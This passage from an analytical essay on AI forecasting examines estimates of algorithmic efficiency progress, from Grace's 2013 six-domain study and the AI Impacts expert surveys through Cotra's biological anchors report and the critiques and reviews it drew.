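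The comparisons on fixed hardware avoid this problem, but they give different rates of progress. In the satisfiability competitions, solving time fell by 10% a year, halving about every six and a half years. In mixed integer programming, a type of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, solving time halved every year. The second result comes from running the 1991 to 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial program, on 1,852 real-world problems.

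Part of this gap may come from how the examples were chosen. Grace noted that mixed integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much, and she trusted competitions planned in advance more than examples that experts picked afterwards. Within satisfiability, too, one problem from a retrospective collection showed a far larger gain than the competitions did, with its solution time falling from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The 2004 report on physics simulations included a similarly striking example, a type of magnetic model for which faster computers had brought a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995 and better methods a further ten-million-fold gain.

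Machine learning, the domain most relevant to later AI forecasts, had the least useful data. Grace could report how accurate systems had become, but not how much less computation they needed to reach a given accuracy. For example, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence had improved only from 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. She also included an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the October 2012 ImageNet contest, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had cut the error rate to 15% while everyone else was at 25%. The winning network was AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown later used as the starting point for their measurements.

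### From a comparison to a rule of thumb

Grace collected these histories to learn about the future, particularly the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. She wrote that if algorithms reliably doubled in quality every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But she warned that past rates were weak evidence about such a period, because advanced AI systems might be more productive researchers than people and attract much more investment. MIRI's announcement of the study, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, gave the same motive and mentioned that the economist Robin Hanson had already discussed one of the findings.

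Later writers cited the study as evidence that algorithms matter about as much as computing power across many fields. As a forecasting rule, this means expecting algorithms to add 50% to 100% as much gain as hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years, then under this rule the computation a task needs would halve every 24 to 48 months, an efficiency gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Grace had thanked for his ideas, thought the evidence showed somewhat faster progress. Ajeya Cotra, who otherwise set Grace's study aside in her 2020 report, cites his view that the six domains were consistent with a halving time of 13 to 36 months, or a yearly factor of 1.9x to 1.26x. Mixed integer programming, at 12 months, is close to the fast end. The chess calculation above gives 36 months, because 20 points a year is a third of the 60 points gained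 from doubling speed. The satisfiability competitions, at about 79 months, are far outside the range.

Christiano's range includes the halving time of 16 months that Hernandez and Brown estimated for image classifiers. The whole range is slower than the central estimates from later studies that fitted scaling laws, which were about 9 months for image classifiers and 8.4 months for language models. Both estimates are uncertain enough that a true halving time of 13 months remains possible. These differences matter in long forecasts, because over ten years a halving time of 36 months gives a 10-fold gain, 13 months gives a 600-fold gain, and 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold.

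Grace's comparison with hardware did worse, and anyone who applied it to deep learning would have expected too little algorithmic progress. Grace found that algorithmic gains were 0.5 to 1 times as large as hardware gains. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured was about 1.6 times the gain from Moore's law over the same years, and a gain of 2.7x a year for language models is nearly three times the gain from Moore's law.

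This criticism applies better to the rule than to the study. Grace described her work as a collection of "first glances" and made no dated prediction about neural networks. She also expected her sample to overstate typical progress, because people tend to write about fast-improving algorithms and to work hardest on whatever they can measure. For deep learning, her findings instead understated progress. AI Impacts, a research group where Grace later worked, noted in its summary that the findings had not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster by 2017.

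### Asking researchers to imagine less progress

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how much each input had mattered to AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and results of the questions about inputs. Each participant received a random three of five questions about an imaginary version of the past decade:

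- For researcher effort, they imagined that "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research", such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000.
- For hardware, they first read that costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. They then imagined that "the cost of computing hardware had fallen by only a factor of 5", or "around half as far on a log scale".
- For data, they imagined "half as much effort put into increasing the size and availability of training datasets".
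- For funding, they imagined that "AI research had half as much funding" in both universities and companies.
- For algorithms, they imagined that "there had been half as much progress in AI algorithms", perhaps with "conceptual insights being half as frequent".

Every question ended with "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Participants answered with a percentage, where 0% meant the change would have made no difference and 100% meant there would have been no progress.

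AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with almost the same wording, although the hardware question now referred to "the last *n* years" instead of ten. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers took part, 17% of those contacted, and that each received only some of the questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from authors at six conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%. Respondents again received random subsets of the questions.

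The table below shows the median answers for 2016 and 2022. The last column gives the order of the estimated effects in 2023, as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Reduced input | Number of answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Estimated effect, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in hardware costs | 64 | 50% | 60% | Largest |
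| Algorithmic progress | 59 | 50% | 50% | Among the two smallest |
| Work on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 68 | 40% | 35% | In between |
| Researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% | Among the two smallest |

Researchers rated hardware and algorithms equally in 2016 but put hardware ahead in the two later surveys. This difference of ten percentage points is weak evidence that they came to see computing power as more important, because the 2016 medians come from about 60 to 70 people each, most of whom probably gave round numbers. Grace and colleagues emphasised how similar the 2023 estimates were across inputs, which they thought counted against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

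*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reported a separate survey that asked about more computing power instead of less. In it, 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. Nearly half expected a smaller increase, so many researchers apparently thought that other constraints, such as a shortage of ideas or data, would soon hold progress back.

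### Measured shares of progress

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image classifiers directly estimates, as rough averages, how much each input contributed to progress. Epoch AI summarises the result as about 45% from greater use of compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. More than three-quarters of the algorithmic share came from using compute more effectively, and the rest from using data more effectively.

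For language models, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of a 2.7x yearly efficiency gain implies a somewhat smaller share for algorithms. If the compute in the largest training runs grows 5x a year, the recent rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithms account for 38% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval gives a range of 27% to 53%. Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, a 25-fold efficiency gain and a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute, imply a share of only 20%.

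The equal medians from 2016 are not directly comparable with Erdil and Besiroglu's equal shares. The survey asked about cheaper hardware, whereas the measured shares cover all growth in compute, including growth from larger budgets. If hardware costs fell 20-fold in a decade, as the survey stated, they would have fallen about sixfold in six years. Larger budgets, longer training runs and other changes would have to explain the remaining 50,000-fold increase in Hernandez and Brown's figures. The survey's funding question covers some of this increase, but it also covers salaries and a laboratory's other spending.

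The same distinction matters for Grace's rule, which compared algorithms with hardware alone. In image classification, algorithms contributed about as much as total compute, which resembles her result, but considerably more than hardware alone.

### Why halving an input doesn't reveal its share

If progress were a simple sum, with 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data, halving the algorithmic part would remove 22.5% of all progress. The median researcher in 2016 said 50%, which in this model would mean that all progress came from algorithms.

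The other answers don't fit a simple sum either. Halving compute, algorithms and data together would remove half of all progress, so the three losses should add up to about 50%. Their medians add up to 140% in 2016 and 160% in 2022. Medians from different groups of people need not add up exactly, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap this wide.

One reasonable explanation is that researchers thought the inputs depended on one another, in which case they could sensibly give high percentages to both hardware and algorithms. In his email to Grace's colleague, for example, LeCun described the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest as his "good old convolutional net", which succeeded because Hinton's team had written very efficient code for graphics chips and could train it in about a week. With slower chips, an old idea might have stayed impractical for years, and the field would have lost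 an algorithmic gain as well as a hardware gain. Funding and researcher effort also overlap with the other inputs, because money pays for chips and researchers, and researchers invent algorithms.

Participants also had to decide what "progress" meant, because AI Impacts told them to think of it "as you naturally conceive of it" and did not specify a scale. If hardware and algorithms had each made AI training 100 times more effective, the total gain would be a factor of 10,000. If algorithms had instead contributed only a factor of 10, the total would be 1,000. That is a loss of 90% on a linear scale but only 25% on a logarithmic one, where the total falls from four orders of magnitude to three. Two researchers with identical beliefs about history could therefore give very different answers.

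"Half as much progress in AI algorithms" is just as ambiguous. If algorithms had improved 20,000-fold in ten years, half as much could mean a 10,000-fold gain or, on a logarithmic scale, a 141-fold gain. The hardware question didn't have this problem because it gave exact factors. The suggestion to imagine half as many conceptual insights doesn't remove the ambiguity, because one insight can produce most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Losing half of the decade's insights could have removed very little or nearly all of the gain, depending on whether the transformer was among them.

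Grace and colleagues suspected that some participants misunderstood the questions in 2023, because they received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected. The sample answers in the 2016 questions may also have influenced participants. The hardware question gave 75% and 20% as examples, and the researcher-effort question gave 50% and 20%, but the algorithms question gave only 20%.

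Other parts of the surveys show how much wording can matter. In 2023, participants asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34. AI Impacts could detect this effect because it asked the question in two ways, but it used only one wording for each question about inputs.

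Finally, many participants had not worked in the field for the whole decade they were judging. The median career length was 6 years in 2016, and the median time in participants' area of AI was 5 years in 2023. Their estimates for the earlier years presumably relied on reading or on what colleagues told them.

### Can anyone score these surveys?

The answers about inputs can't be scored as forecasts because they concern a hypothetical past in which hardware or algorithms improved more slowly, and no future event can show what would have happened. They also don't include a rate of algorithmic progress. A researcher who thought efficiency doubled every year and one who thought it doubled every three years could both have answered 50%.

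The measured shares can't show whether researchers underestimated algorithmic progress, because they describe what happened with the inputs the field actually had. At most, they allow a rough check on the ranking of those inputs by importance. Researchers considered both hardware and algorithms important, and the measurements are consistent with that, but this is a weak test because almost any plausible history would have passed it.

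One of the surveys' dated predictions implies a rate of efficiency growth. In 2016, 42 researchers estimated when a program could beat the best Go players after training on as many games as those players had played. AI Impacts told them that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and that the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000, a 2,000-fold difference. The median estimate was 17.6 years. Closing the gap in that time would mean halving the number of games needed about every 19 months.

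This prediction comes due around the start of 2034, but even then its outcome will be weak evidence about algorithmic efficiency as the other studies measure it. The target limits the number of games but not the computation, so a program could meet it by using far more computation on each game.

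## The 2020 biological anchors report

The surveys asked how much algorithms mattered but not how fast they were improving. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, needed a rate of improvement to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI means AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) assumed that the compute needed to train such a system would halve every two to three and a half years. In the central measurements for language models, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about four times as often.

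People often call the report "Bio Anchors", after the biological comparisons at its centre. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) writes that most of the work was done between May 2019 and July 2020, and that at the time she estimated a roughly 15% chance of TAI by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

### From computation to a date

For each future year, Cotra compared the compute a developer would need to train TAI with the compute a developer could afford. Training becomes affordable in the first year *Y* for which

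*R* / *A*(*Y*) ≤ *P*(*Y*) × *S*(*Y*)

Here *R* is the compute that training would take with 2020 methods, and *A*(*Y*) is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. *P*(*Y*) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *S*(*Y*) is the most any developer would spend on one training run.

Most of the report concerns *R*, the amount of compute TAI would take, which Cotra estimated from six biological comparisons, or anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs over 32 years, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

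The other three anchors assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the model must act before useful feedback arrives. The horizon is between one second and 17 minutes for the short-horizon anchor, up to 12 days for the medium-horizon anchor and up to 32 years for the long-horizon anchor. Training takes more computation with a longer horizon because each piece of feedback takes more computation to obtain.

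Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2025, and then to double about every two years until it neared a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Combining these inputs gave 2052 as the median year in which some developer would be willing and able to pay for the training run. Cotra rounded this to 2050 for TAI itself, because the reasons to expect an earlier date seemed roughly to balance those for a later one. Her sensitivity analysis put the most aggressive plausible median at 2040 and the most conservative at 2080.

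### Sixteen months, adjusted upwards

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. The same paper described a similar trend in mixed integer programming, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra also used Christiano's estimate of a 13-to-36-month halving time, based on Grace's six domains.

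She gave two reasons to expect slower progress towards TAI. The first was that these measurements came from narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the compute it needed only indirectly, through work on other things such as image classifiers or language models.

Her second reason was that a transformative task might combine several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and control of movement. This could slow progress if methods improved for only some of them. For example, suppose vision and language each account for half of the compute, and only the methods for vision improve. After seven years at a halving time of 16 months, the vision half would need 38 times less compute, but the total would have fallen by less than half. The argument does not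 apply if one method improves all the parts at once.

Cotra therefore lengthened the halving time, and acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in how far to go. She expected many readers to change her numbers and thought that some would reasonably adjust in the opposite direction. Her final values differed by anchor:

| Anchor | Probability | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Yearly factor | Approximate limit on total gain |
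|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 years | 1.22x | 100x |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 years | 1.26x | 100x |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 years | 1.26x | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 years | 1.41x | 1,000x |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 years | 1.41x | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10% | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 1.41x | 100,000x |

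The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors would work. The limits apply from 2020 to 2100, and they are larger for the anchors that required more compute because Cotra thought harder problems left more room for improvement. Her figures for the short-horizon anchor are slightly inconsistent. She allowed a gain of about 100x, but her estimate falls only 33x, from 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2100.

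In Cotra's model, efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate at first and levels off as it nears the limit. If the initial rates continued, efficiency would reach the limit between 2040 and 2053, depending on the anchor.

These rates cover gradual improvements to network designs and training methods. Cotra distinguished such improvements from a breakthrough that would make it "broadly feasible" to train a transformative model when that had been impossible before.

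Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and said she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three main ones. She had not studied Grace's work in detail or searched the literature systematically. In the note that introduced *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numerical estimates as "very much in flux" and said that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

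### How far off was the rate?

A single number makes the forecast easier to score. Averaging the six logarithmic rates, weighted by Cotra's probabilities, gives 1.35x a year. Later commentators usually put her forecast at 1.3x a year, a halving time of 32 months, and the calculations below use 1.3x.

Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and found a gain of 2x to 5x a year. That period closely matches the forecast's first five years. Even a gain of 2x a year is well above 1.3x, although the comparison rests on a single pair of models.

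The next table shows the gains that several measured rates would produce from 2020 to 2026. Cotra's rate would produce a 4.8-fold gain over the same period.

| Measured rate | Yearly factor | Gain over six years | Error in the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate after Whitfill's largest possible correction | 1.1x | 1.8x | 2.7 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, low end | 1.8x | 34x | 7 times too low |
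| Ho and colleagues, 2024, central | 2.7x | 390x | 80 times too low |
| Epoch AI's rate, as used in later reviews of Cotra's forecast | 3x | 730x | 150 times too low |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6x | 47,000x | 9,700 times too low |

The forecast was too slow unless Whitfill's criticism removes nearly all of the measured progress. Other reviews of the evidence favour rates even faster than 3x a year. For example, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates recent software progress at roughly 4x a year, with substantial uncertainty. It raises this to perhaps 6.3x to allow for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale.

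Cotra's values look slightly more accurate when compared with the published intervals. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu's interval extends to a halving time of 25.4 months, which just includes the two years that Cotra used for three of her anchors but excludes her values of three and three and a half years. For language models, all of her values lie outside both intervals that Ho and colleagues reported in 2024, the wider of which ends at 17.6 months.

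### Where the error came from

Cotra's forecast could have been too slow because her source gave a low figure or because she adjusted that figure downwards. Logarithms make it possible to separate the two, since yearly factors multiply and their logarithms add. Taking 3x as the true rate:

| Step | Yearly factors | Difference in OOM a year | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the measured rate to Cotra's source | 3x to 1.68x | 0.25 | About 70% |
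| From her source to her forecast | 1.68x to 1.3x | 0.11 | About 30% |
| Total | 3x to 1.3x | 0.36 | 100% |

Her adjustment halved the logarithmic rate of progress, but the 16-month halving time she started from accounted for more than twice as much of the error as the adjustment did. If she had used that figure unchanged, her forecast would still have been too slow by a factor of 1.8 each year. To forecast 3x a year, she would have had to shorten the halving time to about seven and a half months instead of lengthening it.

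How much of the error came from the source and how much from Cotra's adjustment depends on which measurement is right. If the true rate is 2.7x, the source accounts for 65% of the error, and if it is 6x, the source accounts for 83%. At 1.8x, the low end for language models, the source was nearly correct, and Cotra's adjustment caused almost 80% of a much smaller error.

Hernandez and Brown's paper also gave a faster rate of 3.9x a year for machine translation, which is closer to the rates researchers later measured for language models. Cotra had good reason to prefer the image-classification trend, because the translation figure compared only two systems. But the difference between the two rates suggested that the rate could vary greatly between tasks, which her single value for each anchor did not reflect.

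### Alexander's post-mortem

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He credited Cotra with recognising that AI would improve mainly through greater compute, and found that most of her disputed assumptions had held up well. But he considered her median in the 2050s no longer plausible. He mainly blamed her forecast of algorithmic progress, which was 1.3x a year when the actual figure was 3x.

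Alexander explained the mistake by pointing out that Hernandez and Brown had used an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. He argued that progress was faster on harder tasks at the frontier. This can only be part of the explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of 7.7 months was for a target slightly easier than AlexNet's accuracy.

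Some readers suspected instead that Cotra's wish for a reasonable-sounding date influenced her choice of inputs, and that a higher algorithmic rate would have led her to lower some other input. The numbers alone can't rule this out, but the decomposition limits how much of the error in the algorithmic forecast it could explain. If the true rate was 3x, only about 30% of the error came from her discretionary adjustment. The rest came from the only systematic measurement of deep learning efficiency she knew of.

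### Would one correction have been enough?

Alexander went further, claiming that correcting algorithmic progress alone "would have gotten it very close". His own figures, which come from John Crox's 2025 comparison of forecasts with Epoch AI's data, provide a first test of this claim. They imply that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while it actually grew 10.7x, combining 3x from algorithms with 3.6x from physical compute. The physical compute figure matches Cotra's total only by coincidence.

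Dividing Cotra's total of 3.6x by the 1.3x she expected from algorithms leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. Replacing 1.3x with 3x raises her total to 8.3x, which closes 77% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from physical compute, including longer training runs, which Cotra did not model.

Alexander described the distance to human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grew by a constant 3.6x a year from 2020, developers would reach human-level AI in about 22 years, in 2042. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises growth to 8.3x a year and moves the date to 2033, while the fully corrected rate of 10.7x gives 2032. By this calculation, Alexander is right, because correcting the algorithmic rate alone brings the date within about a year and a half of the fully corrected one.

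But the same calculation gives 2042 for Cotra's uncorrected forecast, a decade before her actual median. Her median is later partly because her model gives substantial weight to anchors much further away than 12 orders of magnitude, and partly because growth slows in her model. After 2025, her assumptions give yearly growth of 1.32x from cheaper compute, 1.41x from spending and at most 1.41x from algorithms, or 2.6x in total. Raising the algorithmic rate to 3x would bring the total to 5.6x, only about halfway from 2.6x to 10.7x on a logarithmic scale.

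The limits on total gains are a larger problem for the claim. At 3x a year, efficiency would grow 100-fold in just over four years and 1,000-fold in just over six. If this growth began in 2020, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would reach their limits in 2024 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2026, leaving no room for further algorithmic gains.

A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the one to which Cotra gave the most weight, shows the effect:

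1. Cotra estimated that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and $1 million to train, so a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.
2. With that amount doubling every 2.5 years, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025.
3. If spending then doubled every two years, a developer could afford about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2040.
4. With Cotra's two-year halving time, the compute requirement would fall from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP to its minimum of 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> by 2040. A developer could afford that in the mid-2040s.
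5. With efficiency growing 3x a year, the requirement would reach the same minimum in 2026, but a developer still couldn't afford it until the mid-2040s.
6. With 3x a year and no limit, the requirement would keep falling, and a developer could afford the training run around 2032.

The calculation treats the limit as a sudden stop, but in Cotra's model progress slows gradually before the limit, so a faster rate alone would still have brought the date forward by some years. Most of the change from the mid-2040s to the early 2030s, however, depends on removing the limit as well as raising the rate. Alexander's claim is therefore reasonable only if "algorithmic progress" means both the rate and the limit. Anyone who had known that efficiency was growing 3x a year would probably have raised the limits too, since progress at that rate would have reached two of them by 2024.

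Algorithmic progress matters less for the anchor that requires the least compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* estimated that growth in physical compute alone would exceed that requirement around August 2030.

Alexander cited a recalculation by Crox that put human-level AI at 2030. This does not isolate the effect of the algorithmic forecast, because Crox changed several inputs at once and used Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's that accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

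Cotra's use of single values for algorithmic progress also hid how much her forecast depended on it. Alexander quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who judged the model overconfident because it used fixed values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. In discussion of the draft, Cotra agreed that a proper model would include wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress. A range extending a factor of two either side of the 16-month halving time in her source would have run from eight to 32 months. Ho and colleagues later measured a halving time close to eight months for language models.

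### The case for the defence

Cotra's forecast concerned the compute needed for a transformative task, which nobody has measured. Even if every measurement for image classifiers and language models is accurate, only part of each gain may carry over to such a task. A method that halves the compute needed to predict the next word might help much less with a system that must run a long research project. Cotra's two reasons for caution were about this kind of difference.

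The available evidence gives little support to Cotra's argument that efficiency would rise more slowly for general abilities than for narrow tasks. The broadest measurement so far, of benchmark capability, has a central rate of about 6x a year, compared with 2.7x for next-word prediction. Both rates are very uncertain, and developers can tune their models for benchmarks in a way that they cannot for a task no model has yet performed.

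A better defence is that Cotra forecast improvement over 2020 methods, which already included the transformer. The 2.7x rate covers 2012 to 2023, so it includes the switch to transformers from older designs. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they measured to that switch. Byrnes estimated that other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amounted to about 30% a year, the same rate Cotra forecast.

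That match is partly a coincidence, because Byrnes and Cotra defined progress differently. Byrnes counted better data separately, but Cotra was interested in how much the compute needed for a fixed task had fallen, and better data also reduces that compute. He also excluded the Chinchilla correction, which was published in 2022 and so counts as progress over 2020 methods. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b starts from a 2020 transformer and includes both kinds of gain, and even its low end is 2x a year. The starting date could explain much of the gap between 1.3x and 2.7x, but probably not all of it.

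The forecast also ran to 2100, so a few fast years do not necessarily disprove it. Cotra expected progress to slow eventually, and it may if researchers run out of large improvements. How much a slowdown would help her forecast depends on the rate since 2020. At 2x a year, efficiency would have grown 64-fold by 2026, which is within all her limits. At 3x, it would have grown 729-fold, more than the lifetime and short-horizon anchors allowed for the whole period. The medium-horizon anchor would allow only a further 1.4x over the remaining 74 years. For her long-run totals to hold for those anchors, either progress would have to stop almost completely or most of the gains in language models would have to be useless for TAI.

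Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, defended the method on different grounds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on when TAI might arrive. Slow algorithmic progress is a cautious assumption when estimating the latest plausible date, because faster progress only brings the date forward, but it is a poor assumption when estimating the earliest. As Alexander notes, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as the median forecast in 2026.

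## Forecasters who expected faster progress in 2021 and 2022

Several people disputed Cotra's rate in 2021 and 2022, before most of the measurements that now contradict it existed. Most gave no rate of their own. Marius Hobbhahn did, but his best guess was still slower than the central estimates that researchers later published for language models.

### Testing the rate against history

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method. He wrote much of the essay as an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy. Participants in the debate that followed used 2.5 years as Cotra's halving time for algorithms, which is within her range of 2 to 3.5 years.

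Yudkowsky tested this rate by applying it to the past. If efficiency had grown so slowly, he argued, old methods should be able to match recent results with only a little more compute:

- Techniques from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute.
- The technology of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.
- Methods from before deep learning should be able to reproduce any 2021 result with about 50 times the compute.

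These multiples follow from the halving time, which gives a 16-fold gain in ten years and an almost 50-fold gain in fourteen. Yudkowsky thought all three conclusions were plainly false.

Later evidence supports him on GPT-2, because Ho and colleagues' interval for the transformer's compute saving starts at 3.3x, which is more than twofold. For Go, the only figure is Hernandez and Brown's guess of a 1,000-fold saving over a 2013 method. Cotra could have run both tests herself in 2020, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the Go guess appeared in the paper she relied on most.

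Cotra replied in the comments that the tests did not match her definition. She defined the compute requirement in a given year as the amount of compute a good research team, about the size of AlphaGo's, would buy if it had two to five years and as much money as it needed. Because the team could invent new methods in that time, her forecast did not imply that unaltered 2006 software could play Go well. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, but she was unsure how much more.

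This reply is better as an answer to the Go test than as a defense of the rate. If the team gets the same amount of research time in every year, the requirement is lower in every year, but it should still fall at the same pace.

Paul Christiano had commissioned tests comparing a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. Cotra did not have these results in 2020. With about 20 years of better software, a team could have won in 1995 with one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. The compute needed therefore halved every three and a half years, which matches the slowest value in Cotra's report and supports Cotra's rate. Software seemed far more important for the harder target of reaching the 2015 standard, because more compute could not realistically bring Fritz up to that level. This second result supported Yudkowsky's objection.

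Another commenter, Mark Xu, proposed an explanation in which every algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more improves it, and new algorithms mainly extend this range. Old and new methods would then perform similarly at small scales. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute. Xu had the mechanism roughly right, but he used it to argue that most progress came from hardware, and he did not forecast a rate.

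### New paradigms and occasional breakthroughs

Yudkowsky did not offer a faster halving time than Cotra's. A commenter in the debate quoted his 2008 essay, in which he had written that he could use his understanding of optimisation to say when progress should speed up, but not to say that a doubling time should be cut in half. Scott Alexander, summarising the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), noted that Yudkowsky gave few numbers. One exception was the 50-50 odds on 2030 that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously. Inferring an expected rate of efficiency growth from even a firm date for advanced AI would also require assuming how much compute such a system needs.

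Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods had not succeeded by the 2050s, researchers would probably have discovered a new paradigm before then. A smooth rate of progress describes such a discovery badly, because a halving time is not meaningful when the new approach can perform a task that the old one could not perform with any affordable amount of compute.

So far, Yudkowsky has been right only about the direction of Cotra's error. Measured efficiency rose much faster than Cotra expected, but developers went on training large neural networks, and Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the kind of shift Yudkowsky seemed to predict had not happened. Yudkowsky's historical tests were better evidence against the 2.5-year figure than his argument about future paradigms was.

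Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He defended Cotra's framework but thought that a 2.5-year halving time described only "normal incremental progress". He argued that important ideas, or accumulations of smaller ones, arrive about once a decade, and that counting them would make the average faster. His evidence was that he found it hard to believe AI in 2040 would still consist of large neural networks trained by the methods of 2021.

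Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky considered the 2.5-year rate too fast for most periods and thought gains were rapid only after a new approach appeared. Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary progress was probably slower than that rate. He still expected breakthroughs to make the long-run average faster, although their timing would make that average very hard to predict.

Kokotajlo gave no number, but we can roughly calculate how large his breakthroughs would have to be. A halving time of 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain in a decade, while the 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues measured gives about 20,000-fold. If there were one breakthrough per decade, it would have to supply the remaining factor of about 1,300. The transformer is the best candidate, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that its efficiency gain over LSTMs was 352x at the amount of training compute typical in 2023.

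His explanation therefore fits the years from 2012 to 2023 fairly well, but it fits the years after 2020 less well because the transformer already existed by then. The Chinchilla correction of 2022 was an important new idea, but Epoch AI credits most recent gains to better data. Kokotajlo was right that Cotra's rate was too slow, and he correctly identified one of the reasons in the historical record. His expectation that something will replace large neural networks by 2040 has not yet been tested.

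### A complaint about the source

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist criticized the evidence behind Cotra's forecast, arguing mainly that her model depended on Moore's law continuing. As Astral Codex Ten quotes him, he added almost in passing that her forecast for algorithms rested on "one paper about ImageNet classifiers". He approved of her openness about how little time she had spent on algorithmic progress, but complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

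Nostalgebraist's phrase "one paper" slightly exaggerates the problem, but Cotra's other sources suggested a similar or slower pace, so they would not have corrected her forecast. If the true rate was 3x a year, her choice of source caused about 70% of her error, which means Nostalgebraist had found the weakest part of the forecast.

However, he did not claim that the true rate was faster, so his criticism deserves credit as a diagnosis but not as a forecast. He told readers to trust the estimate less, which would have been equally good advice if the estimate had been too high. He also needed no new data, because everything he criticised was in Cotra's report.

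### Hobbhahn's alternative inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) changed several of Cotra's inputs and reran her model. His best guess for the algorithmic halving time was 1.3 to 1.6 years, and an aggressive version used 1 to 1.3 years.

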